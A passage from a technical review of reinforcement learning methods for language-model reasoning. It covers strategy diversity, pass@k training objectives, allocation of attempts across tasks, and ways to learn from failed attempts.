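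SPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as GRPO does, so finer credit assignment can't explain its results. Its pass@k is higher than GRPO's, which is some evidence against a large loss of coverage, although SPO also samples uncertain tasks more often, and that may have helped.

The coverage results from Bai and colleagues point the same way, but the differences amount to very few problems. After 500 updates, the model trained on single attempts solved one more of the 90 one-turn problems within 16 attempts than the model trained with GRPO, and two more of the 90 Python problems. The starting models could already solve about half of these problems within 16 attempts, so many of the solutions weren't rare. A test with 16 attempts per problem could easily miss the loss of strategies that appear once in hundreds of attempts.

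A direct test would compare one attempt per task with eight, using the same baseline, task selection and handling of policy lag for both. It would also record when the model first solved each hard training problem. Xu and Ding describe a variant of SPO that would make this comparison possible, because it attempts each task several times per update but keeps the running estimate as the baseline. They suggest that the repeated attempts could produce a learning signal sooner on hard tasks.

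## Do more attempts find different strategies, or repeat the same one?

Extra attempts at a task often repeat the strategy the model was already most likely to use. A group of eight attempts can contain eight different texts but only one or two strategies, so the group size $n$ overstates how much the model explores. In some experiments, changing what training rewards or how the model samples increased coverage more than adding attempts did.

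### Different texts, same strategy

Suppose a model knows eight strategies for a task. If it chooses each equally often, eight attempts include 5.3 different strategies on average. If it chooses one of them 93% of the time and each of the other seven 1% of the time, eight attempts include an average of 1.5 different strategies, and 64 attempts include 4.3. In both cases, the attempts are independent and may all be worded differently.

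Strategies are hard to count automatically, so Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted different final answers to maths questions instead. In their GRPO runs, a group of eight attempts at a question contained an average of 2.3 different answers if the model had already solved that question, and 4.8 if it had not. Answers are an imperfect substitute for strategies because two methods can reach the same answer, and one faulty method can produce several wrong answers through arithmetic slips.

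### Diversity loss on the training tasks

Many researchers have found that reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied on test problems. Song and colleagues looked for this loss of variety on the training questions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tracked how many questions each had solved at least once during training. They compared this with sampling each model, as it was before reinforcement learning, the same number of times on the same questions.

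At first, the models in training solved new questions faster than the original models, but they later slowed down and ended up solving fewer questions than the original models had in the same number of attempts. They also gave fewer different answers to the questions they had never solved. Every attempt at those questions had failed, so GRPO's advantages on them were zero, and the loss of variety must have spread from other questions. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation.

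This is good evidence for the mechanism described earlier, in which updates on other tasks make a solution rarer between visits. Sampling the original model shows what happens when the probabilities stay fixed. The loss occurred with groups of 8 and 16 attempts. Neither this study nor the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues included a single-rollout run for comparison.

Test results showed the same pattern. When the Qwen model trained on 3,840 harder questions, its pass@1 was 0.403 at its best point and 0.399 at the end. Its pass@32 fell from 0.627 to 0.580, so tracking only pass@1 would have missed most of the decline.

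### When larger groups add few new update directions

*SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for repetition in the gradients instead of the answers. Each attempt $i$ has a direction $s_i$ in which moving the model's parameters would make its response more likely. If two attempts have nearly the same direction, the second adds little to what the model can learn from the first.

They measured this with two numbers. The participation ratio estimates how many different directions a set of gradients covers:

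$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the gradients. The participation ratio is 1 for eight parallel gradients and 8 for eight perpendicular gradients of equal length.

The effective sample size measures how well the attempts' updates add up after each direction has been multiplied by its advantage:

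$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\|\sum_i A_i s_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|A_i s_i\|^2}$$

It is 8 for eight identical updates, 1 for eight perpendicular ones of equal length, and 0 if they cancel completely.

Chang and colleagues varied the group size from 2 to 256. Neither the number of directions covered nor the effective sample size grew in proportion to group size. When they kept the total number of attempts fixed, larger groups covered somewhat more directions but had a smaller effective sample size. The researchers attribute this to the cancellation described earlier, which makes a group's update depend only on the differences between its attempts.

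The cancellation only removes noise, so it is not a loss. The useful finding is that the remaining differences are small. A group of attempts can also be useful even when its effective sample size is low. For example, if the squared length of the average update is a thousandth of the noise in one attempt, 256 attempts have an effective sample size of only about 1.3, but their average is still far more accurate than a single attempt.

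The paper introduces SALT, which changes how much each attempt counts. It finds the main directions that the attempts in a batch share and keeps the usual advantages along them. Outside those directions, it keeps only positive advantages and gives them more weight when cancellation is strong. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the gradient estimate.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight attempts per question, GRPO raised average pass@1 on five benchmarks from 50.3% to 51.2%. Adding SALT raised it to 53.6%. Adding a bonus for more random token choices instead resulted in 51.0%, so more varied text alone did not help. Across the main settings, SALT added 2.41 percentage points on average and made training about 7.7% slower. The gains were largest where the updates cancelled most, with 3.7 points on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles compared with 1.3 on the HumanEval coding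 test.

Attempts at different tasks also overlapped. Making one attempt at each of 128 tasks therefore avoids repeating a task, but doesn't guarantee that the model learns 128 different things.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Ordinary training rewards each attempt separately, so it gives the model no reason to spread its attempts over several strategies. An alternative is to maximise pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The chain rule gives the gradient for one task:

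$$\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

Ordinary training gives $\nabla_\theta\,p$ a weight of 1. The factor $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is the chance that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail, which is the only case where success on the remaining attempt matters.

| Success probability, $p$ | Weight for $k = 8$ |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000008 |

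Tasks with a success probability below about 0.26 get more weight than in ordinary training, and easier ones get less. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks equally. *RSPO* (2025) explains that a task the model solves half the time can be ignored because, with $k = 10$, the chance that all ten attempts fail is below one in a thousand.

### Estimating the weight from a group

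The true $p$ is unknown, but a group can supply an unbiased estimate of the weight. Suppose that $c$ of $n$ attempts succeed. For each success, the algorithm considers every possible set of $k-1$ other attempts from the group and calculates the share of these sets that contain only failures:

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}$$

It then multiplies the success by $k$ times this share. With 16 attempts and $k = 8$, the results are as follows.

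| Successes in the group | Share of sets with only failures | Weight of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

As with RLOO, the estimate is right on average because it leaves out the attempt it applies to. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* derives the same leave-one-out weight by differentiating pass@k directly. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) extends the method to rewards other than 0 and 1. The version Walder and Karkhanis prefer credits each attempt with how much it raises the best reward in a set.

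For 0/1 rewards, this version never gives an attempt a negative advantage, so the advantages don't average to zero. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose advantages do average to zero, to make training more stable.

Walder and Karkhanis also prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists when $n$ is smaller than $k$, because the average of any quantity computed from $n$ outcomes is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$, and pass@k has degree $k$. A single success shows which response to make more likely, but there are no other attempts in the group from which to judge how much weight it should have.

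A single-rollout method could instead use a running estimate $\hat p$ in $k(1-\hat p)^{k-1}$. The resulting weight would be approximate, and errors in $\hat p$ can change it considerably. For $k = 8$, if the estimate is 0.125 and the true probability is 0.05, the weight is 3.1 instead of 5.6.

### What pass@k training achieves

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 16 attempts per task in every run and changed only the objective. Besides maths and code, they used easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, which require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The table gives percentages for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, averaged over three runs.

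| | Trained for pass@1 | Trained for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, pass@1 | 22.2 | 20.7 |
| MATH, pass@16 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Code, pass@1 | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| Code, pass@16 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| ARC-AGI-1, pass@1 | 2.0 | 26.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1, pass@16 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| ARC-AGI-1 training tasks solved at least once | 12.0 | 84.1 |

On maths and code, the new objective increased coverage but made the model a little less reliable. On ARC-AGI-1, it improved both by a wide margin. The last row is a direct count of discoveries during training. Both runs used the same number of attempts per task, so that number can't explain the difference.

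Neither objective provides a training signal when every attempt in a group fails, so the extra discoveries must come from how training uses the successes it already has. Ordinary training keeps reinforcing tasks that the model can solve, which can make its responses to other tasks less varied. The pass@8 objective largely stops reinforcing a task once the model is likely to solve it within eight attempts. This fits the higher entropy that Walder and Karkhanis measured in their maths runs.

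The loss of pass@1 is avoidable. In another run, the model was trained for pass@8 during the first 1,500 steps and for pass@1 afterwards. It matched ordinary training on pass@1 and beat it on pass@k for every larger $k$ tested.

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin et al., 2025) reached a similar result with a different method. Its simplest version divides the attempts into sets of $k$ and gives every attempt in a set the best reward that any of them earned. A failed attempt can then get credit for another attempt's success, a problem that *RSPO* calls hitchhiking. A second version forms overlapping sets at random from the same attempts. With 32 attempts, it reached about the same pass@k as the simplest version did with 128. A third version replaces the random sets with an exact average over all possible sets.

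In these experiments, pass@k on test problems kept rising under the new objective while it levelled off under ordinary training, and pass@1 did not get worse. The models had already gone through ordinary training, so the new objective helped at a stage when the old one was producing little further improvement.

### Two correct strategies on one task

The pass@k objective changes how much each task counts, but it does not by itself favour one correct strategy over another. Suppose one correct strategy has probability 0.3, another has 0.01, and all other attempts fail, so $p = 0.31$. In a softmax with one parameter per strategy, $\nabla_\theta\,p$ raises the common strategy's parameter 30 times as fast as the rare one's. The pass@8 objective multiplies both changes by the same factor, about 0.6, so the gap between them still widens. It protects the rare strategy only indirectly, because this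 factor falls almost to zero as $p$ rises and the gap then nearly stops growing.

When pass@k is averaged over several tasks, it can favour a mix of strategies if the model can't tell in advance which one will work. Suppose two tasks look alike to the model, but one can be solved only with strategy A and the other only with strategy B. Average pass@1 is 0.5 however the model divides its attempts. Average pass@2 is also 0.5 if the model always uses A, but it rises to 0.75 if the model picks A or B at random, with equal probability, on each attempt.

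### Bonuses for rare answers

Song and colleagues reward variety within a single task. One of their methods keeps a count $N(x,a)$ of how often the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$, and adds a bonus to the advantage in proportion to

$$\min\big(1,\; 1/\sqrt{N(x,a)}\big)$$

On its own, this bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it rewarded too many repeats of wrong answers. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until the model has given it four times, and a penalty after that. For the Qwen model trained on harder questions, this raised the best pass@1 from 0.403 to 0.419 and the best pass@32 from 0.627 to 0.642.

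Another method penalises an answer for appearing more than once in the same group of attempts. It increased the number of different answers per group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions, and left it at 2.3 on solved ones. It also preserved coverage better. The Llama model trained on MATH finished with a pass@32 of 0.426, compared with 0.395 under GRPO, although results varied by about 0.02 between runs.

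A single-rollout method could use the count, which builds up over successive visits, but not the penalty for repetition, which needs a group. Neither the count nor the penalty can distinguish two strategies that lead to the same answer. Both also depend on tasks having a short list of possible answers, which bug fixes and long agent runs lack. In the experiments, even the original models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average.

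### Changing how the model samples

Sample-then-forget, the method in *EEPO* (2025), makes the second half of a group of attempts differ from the first. The model makes four attempts at a task. A temporary copy of the model is then trained for one step to make those four responses less likely, and the copy makes four more attempts. GRPO trains the original model on all eight. The forgetting step applies mainly to tokens the model was confident about, and only when the model's entropy has fallen below a threshold.

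A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 21.0% accuracy on four maths benchmarks with GRPO, 23.2% with GRPO and more attempts per question, and 26.1% with *EEPO*. The benefit of adding attempts levelled off quickly. Most of *EEPO*'s lead over GRPO came from one small competition set, AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.0%. *EEPO* also led on average with two other models. With one of these, an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 38.3%, compared with 35.1% for GRPO with more attempts.

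Gradient-guided exploration instead changes the reward after sampling. In *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025), an attempt gets a larger reward, up to a fixed limit, if it would move the model's parameters in a new direction, and repetitive attempts count for less. On Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, this method outperformed GRPO with an entropy bonus on pass@1, pass@k and the majority vote of 16 attempts.

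The method produced more attempts whose gradients were perpendicular or opposed to one another. When a success and a failure have opposite gradients, both push the model in the same direction, because their advantages also have opposite signs. The cancellation that Chang and colleagues describe happens when a success and a failure have similar gradients.

### Does training find new strategies or reweight old ones?

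Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. Their main evidence is that the original model often overtakes the trained one when both get hundreds of attempts per problem. Others attribute this result to the training method and expect better objectives to preserve or extend the range of problems a model can solve.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains that a 0/1 reward does not single out one best policy, because every policy that is always correct earns an expected reward of 1, whether it uses one solution or a thousand. Dymetman treats the filtered model, which is the original model with its wrong responses removed, as the natural ideal. If the original uses correct solution A in 6% of attempts and correct solution B in 2%, and otherwise fails, the filtered model uses A 75%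 of the time and B 25%, but a policy that always uses A earns the same reward.

Many training recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{original}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the original ones. Among policies that are always correct, the KL penalty favours the filtered model, and the best possible policy approaches it as $\beta$ approaches zero. In practice, a network may be unable to represent that policy. If so, a small $\beta$ makes correctness matter far more than staying close to the original, and the easiest way to be correct is to memorise a few answers.

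Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't use the first symbol when it chooses the last. With $\beta = 0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. With $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone, although the same kind of policy could have stayed much closer to the filtered model.

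The calculation used exact gradients, so more attempts per task would not have prevented the collapse. Even a policy that could represent the filtered model collapsed when $\beta$ was small from the start, but it did much better when training began from a solution found with a larger $\beta$. The example is tiny, but it shows that variety can be lost for reasons other than too few samples.

One remedy is to reverse the KL divergence, so that it penalises the policy for dropping correct solutions that the original model had. Dymetman cites experiments by Li and colleagues (2025) in which this kind of change improved both pass@1 and pass@k. In his work with Kruszewski and colleagues (2026), objectives closer to the reversed divergence gave more varied solutions but were somewhat less accurate.

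However, preserving variety is a different goal from finding a better strategy. In the earlier example, A succeeds 60% of the time, B always succeeds, and the policy starts out using B 2% of the time. The filtered model would use B only 3.3% of the time, because filtering also keeps all of A's successes.

The ARC-AGI-1 results are strong evidence that the training method matters. Changing only the objective raised the number of training tasks solved sevenfold, so the original model's abilities do not explain the lower figure. It is harder to say whether the extra solutions were new. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so training technically only changes how likely each response is. The practical test is whether the trained model reaches solutions that the original model would not produce in the same number of attempts.

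Song and colleagues came close to testing this with 996 questions that their Llama model had failed 512 times each. The model solved more of these questions during training with their exploration methods than with GRPO, but training on them didn't meaningfully improve its performance on test problems. The original model may also have been able to produce some of the solutions, but only rarely.

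## What helps when every attempt at a task fails?

Suppose a policy solves a task once in 1,000 attempts. Eight attempts will all fail 99.2% of the time, and 512 attempts will all fail 60% of the time. Giving every task 512 attempts instead of eight would take 64 times as much sampling, and many of the extra attempts would go to tasks that didn't need them. Two approaches require less sampling. One moves attempts from tasks that need few to tasks that need more. In the best results so far, this has nearly halved the sampling needed to reach a given score, but it helps little with tasks as hard as the one above. The other approach learns from the failed attempts, which requires information that a pass/fail checker does not supply.

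Changing the prompt sometimes helps. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about 1 billion parameters answered only 0.08% of grade-school maths questions correctly. At that rate, only about 40 of the 6,400 groups of eight attempts in a 200-update run would contain a success. A different prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, enough for 80% of groups to contain both successes and failures.

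Some tasks usually remain out of reach whatever the prompt. In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with groups of eight attempts per task. At one point early in training, every attempt failed in almost 95% of groups, and this was still true of about 20% late in the run. They calculated that a task with success probability $p$ needs an average of $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$ attempts to produce both a success and a failure. This comes to three attempts when $p$ is 0.5, 100 when it is 0.01 and 1,000 when it is 0.001.

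### Discarding silent groups

Dynamic sampling, introduced in *DAPO* (2025), fills each update with groups that provide a training signal. The system samples a group of attempts for every task in a batch, discards groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, and draws more tasks until it has enough groups for an update. The discarded attempts still use compute.

Adding dynamic sampling to a 32-billion-parameter model's training raised its score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the paper's techniques. But the comparison did not control for the number of attempts. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a maths model for Chinese schools, found that dynamic sampling could require three to nine times more samples per batch. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), it added over 25% to the time per update, and accuracy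 after about 75 updates was higher without it.

Dynamic sampling replaces groups whose attempts all receive the same reward. Those groups would have contributed nothing, so replacing them makes the whole update larger but leaves each task's share of the expected update unchanged. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) attributes a bias towards tasks of medium difficulty to dynamic sampling, because the filter removes most groups from hard tasks, but the bias comes from using the same group size for every task. *Reinforce-Ada* addresses this by giving harder tasks more attempts.

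*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also objects that, on very hard tasks, the filter increases the average penalty for a wrong answer far more than the average reward for a right one. This is true, but mainly because the filter removes wrong answers whose advantage was zero. The advantages in each remaining group still add up to zero, so a group's only success counts as much as all its failures together.

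### Testing each task with a few attempts first

Pilot-Commit avoids paying for a full group before it knows whether a task is useful. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, describe how it works with groups of 64:

1. The policy makes 16 pilot attempts at each of 384 tasks.
2. The system skips tasks with a success rate above 0.75 and defers those below 0.125 to a later pass through the training set. If all 16 attempts succeed, it removes the task permanently.
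3. The policy makes 48 more attempts at each of 128 remaining tasks and trains on all 64 attempts.

An update takes 12,288 attempts, compared with 8,192 for GRPO and 24,576 for the version of DAPO tested, which always samples three times as many tasks as it needs. The table shows how many million attempts each method took to reach the same average accuracy on maths benchmarks.

| Model size | Group size | Pilot-Commit | GRPO | DAPO |
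|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 10.57 | 15.97 | 42.02 |
| 4 billion | 64 | 1.66 | 2.50 | Not reached |
| 8 billion | 64 | 1.04 | 1.56 | 2.70 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 2.15 | 4.10 | 4.92 |
| 1.5 billion | 16 | 1.93 | 1.97 | 4.49 |
| 4 billion | 16 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.69 |
| 8 billion | 16 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 14 billion | 16 | 0.51 | 0.52 | Not reached |

With large groups, Pilot-Commit needed a third to almost a half fewer attempts than GRPO. With groups of 16, where the pilot uses half of each group, it needed 2% to 30% fewer. DAPO did better than GRPO per update, but it sampled so many attempts for each update that it needed more overall in every setting.

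To reach the lower threshold of 0.125, a task needs at least two successes in 16 pilot attempts, which is unlikely when successes are rare. If a task's success probability is 0.01, the pilot has a 15% chance of finding at least one success but only a 1% chance of finding at least two. So when the pilot does find a rare success, the system usually defers the task without training on it.

Kim and colleagues expect hard tasks to become easier as the policy improves, and Pilot-Commit returns to them often. In one run of 1,000 updates, it made about 6.2 passes through its shrinking set of tasks, while GRPO made 1.5. But returning to a task helps only if training on other tasks has made the missing solution more common. Song and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that such training can make it rarer.

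Of the lower thresholds tested, 0.125 gave the best accuracy, and accuracy was slightly worse with 0.375 or no lower threshold. These results are for average accuracy, which can rise even while the policy loses rare solutions. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* points out that permanently removing tasks can also hide losses, because training no longer checks whether the policy can still solve them. In a GRPO run that Kim and colleagues checked, 81% of the tasks fully solved in the second pass were still fully solved in the third.

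### Choosing where each attempt goes

A system can also decide after every attempt which task to try next. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, treat this as a planning problem. Their method, AdaRoll-GRPO, keeps a Beta distribution for each task's unknown success probability, as SPO does. It starts with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, which treats every probability as equally likely, and gives every result equal weight, so after five failures in a row the estimate is 1/7, or 14%. If $\hat p_j$ is the current estimate for task $j$, the value of attempting that task next is

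$$\hat p_j\,V(\text{after a success}) + (1-\hat p_j)\,V(\text{after a failure})$$

where $V$ is the expected usefulness of the final set of results if all later choices are the best available. The method works backwards from the last attempt, calculates the best choice in every possible situation and stores the answers in a table. Training only has to look them up. The table grows so quickly with the number of tasks that one of the main setups planned for just four tasks and 16 attempts on each processor.

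The method averaged eight attempts per task, the same as GRPO, and improved accuracy in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. The gains ranged from 0.15 to 11.2 percentage points and averaged 4.2. On MATH, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 42.6% to 48.6%. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues used test accuracy to choose the planning objective, so these gains may be somewhat overstated.

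That objective maximises the smallest reward variance among the tasks in a batch. It treats a task with only successes the same as one with only failures, because both have zero variance. In the batches examined, the method sampled more than eight attempts at many tasks the policy had already mastered, in order to find a failure. The accuracy gains are therefore weak evidence that the method helps by finding rare successes.

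Another objective counts the tasks with at least one success. Further attempts at a solved task add nothing to this count, so the remaining attempts go to unsolved tasks, starting with those that seem most likely to be solved. By my calculation from the reported scores, this objective beat GRPO in 12 of the 14 combinations, but its average accuracy was 1.3 points below that of the default.

### Dividing 64 attempts among eight tasks

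To see how much the allocation rule matters, suppose eight tasks share 64 attempts and have success probabilities ranging from 0.95 to 0.001. Under uniform sampling, each task gets eight attempts. Under two other rules, each task first gets five pilot attempts, which leaves 24. The remaining 24 go to tasks with mixed results under one rule, as in Pilot-Commit, and to tasks with no successes under the other.

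The last column follows Li and colleagues, who divide the budget to maximise the total value of all the groups. They value $N$ attempts at a task as

$$\big[1-p^N-(1-p)^N\big]\;p(1-p)^2$$

The first factor is the chance of getting both a success and a failure. The second approximates how much an update would raise the success probability and is highest at $p = 1/3$. The example assumes at least two attempts at each task and a known $p$. In practice, Li and colleagues estimate $p$ from the previous pass.

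| Success probability | Successes in 5 pilot attempts | Uniform | Pilot, then mixed tasks | Pilot, then unsolved tasks | Highest total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 2 |

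Favouring tasks with mixed results leaves the four hardest tasks with fewer attempts than uniform sampling does. Favouring unsolved tasks gives each of them six more attempts after the pilot. Those six attempts have a 47% chance of solving a task if its success rate is 0.1 per attempt, but only a 6% chance at 0.01 and 0.6% at 0.001. Using all 64 attempts on the hardest task would give only a 6% chance of solving it.

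The value formula helps moderately hard tasks a lot and the two hardest almost not at all. In real training, Li and colleagues' method took attempts from tasks where learning had levelled off and gave as many as 93 to some especially hard problems. It raised average maths scores by about 2 to 4 points compared with uniform groups using the same total number of attempts. They estimate that uniform groups would need about twice the computation to match it.

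Many other rules have the same weakness. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes several that favour tasks with a success rate near one half, and SPO's choice of uncertain tasks works similarly. One of them scores tasks by $p(1-p)$, which is 250 times as high at 0.5 as at 0.001. This scoring makes sense for the next update, but it ignores what a first success could make possible later. An older approach favours tasks on which performance is changing, which brings back tasks the model is forgetting. It doesn't help with a task the model has never solved, because the success rate on that task stays at zero.

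A better strategy can also be rare on a task that the policy usually solves. If the usual strategy works 80% of the time and a rare one always works, Pilot-Commit will skip the task as too easy more than half the time.

### Turning failures into guided retries

When a success would take thousands of attempts, feedback on the failures may be a more efficient way to find one. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, which uses written feedback to guide new attempts. R3L, described earlier, also retries failed attempts, but GOLF combines the lessons from a whole group of attempts.

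In GOLF, the policy first makes a group of attempts, and each failure receives a critique. GOLF puts the failures and critiques into one prompt, which the policy uses to make a second group of attempts. If every original attempt failed and a retry succeeds, GOLF replaces one of the failures with the successful retry, so the group now provides a learning signal.

The policy must learn to produce the successful retry without the feedback, so GOLF compares each token's probability with and without it. A token might have a probability of 0.9 with the feedback and 0.01 without. The usual correction would multiply the token's update by 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. GOLF's adjusted correction multiplies it by about 0.09, so the policy learns more from tokens it would rarely have produced without the feedback.

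On three chat benchmarks, GOLF reached the final score of ordinary GRPO in 2.1 to 2.3 times fewer training steps. But each GOLF step includes a second group of attempts. If both methods used the same group size, GOLF generated about twice as many responses per step, and so needed only slightly fewer attempts in total. On code, where it needed 1.5 times fewer steps, it would have used more attempts than GRPO.

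GOLF also improved final results. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it scored 58.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.1% with GRPO. Its pass@k was also higher at every $k$ from 1 to 128 on the two maths benchmarks tested, which is some evidence of better coverage as well as reliability.

A pass/fail checker can't supply the critiques. For chat, Huang and colleagues used a judge model with 235 billion parameters. For maths, the critiques drew on the correct answer, so a retry may succeed by following a hint instead of sound reasoning. Useful feedback is easier to get for code, where error messages and failed tests provide it.

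Sharing feedback across attempts helped but was not essential. When each retry used only one failed attempt and its critique, average performance fell by 12.2% on chat, 6.6% on maths and 2.0% on instruction following. A single-rollout method could use this simpler version, but it would need an extra attempt after a failure.

### Telling one failure from another

Prism-GRPO gets a signal from failures without a retry by scoring how well the policy carried out each attempt. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, developed it for robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The reward is

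$$R = \text{success} + 0.2\,q$$

where success is 0 or 1 and the quality score $q$ runs from 0 to 1. In the main experiments, $q$ is higher when the robot avoids hitting objects it isn't supposed to touch. Failures earn between 0 and 0.2 and successes between 1 and 1.2, so even a clumsy success beats the cleanest failure.

Suppose all eight attempts fail, one with a quality of 0.9 and the others with 0.4, so their rewards are 0.18 and 0.08. With the leave-one-out baseline, the best failure has an advantage of 0.10 and each of the others about −0.014. These advantages are a tenth of what they would be under a pass/fail reward if the best attempt had succeeded and the others had failed. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove this difference in size and treat the best failure as if it had succeeded, so Deng and colleagues omit the division.

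On four simulated tasks, Prism-GRPO matched ordinary GRPO's best success rate with 22% to 56% fewer attempts. Some of the gain may come simply from no longer discarding silent groups. On one task, replacing the quality score with random numbers still saved 24% of attempts, compared with 41% for the real score. On another, random scores never matched GRPO's best success rate, while the real score saved 56%.

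With 512 attempts per update, Prism-GRPO helped most with groups of eight, helped less with groups of 16, and made almost no difference with groups of 32. Larger groups less often fail to provide a learning signal, so a graded reward has less to recover. A graded reward can therefore partly substitute for a larger group. It might also help single-rollout training, where a critic could supply the baseline, but Deng and colleagues did not test this.

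Prism-GRPO needs a quality score that rises with the chance of success. In scenes with both outcomes, successful attempts nearly always had better average quality than failed ones. When every attempt fails, this comparison is impossible, and the score could reward the wrong behaviour. For example, it could favour a robot that hits nothing because it never moves. Robot tasks do provide measurements such as contact force and smoothness, but a pass/fail checker provides nothing comparable for a wrong maths answer, so a second model would have to judge which failure was closer to correct.
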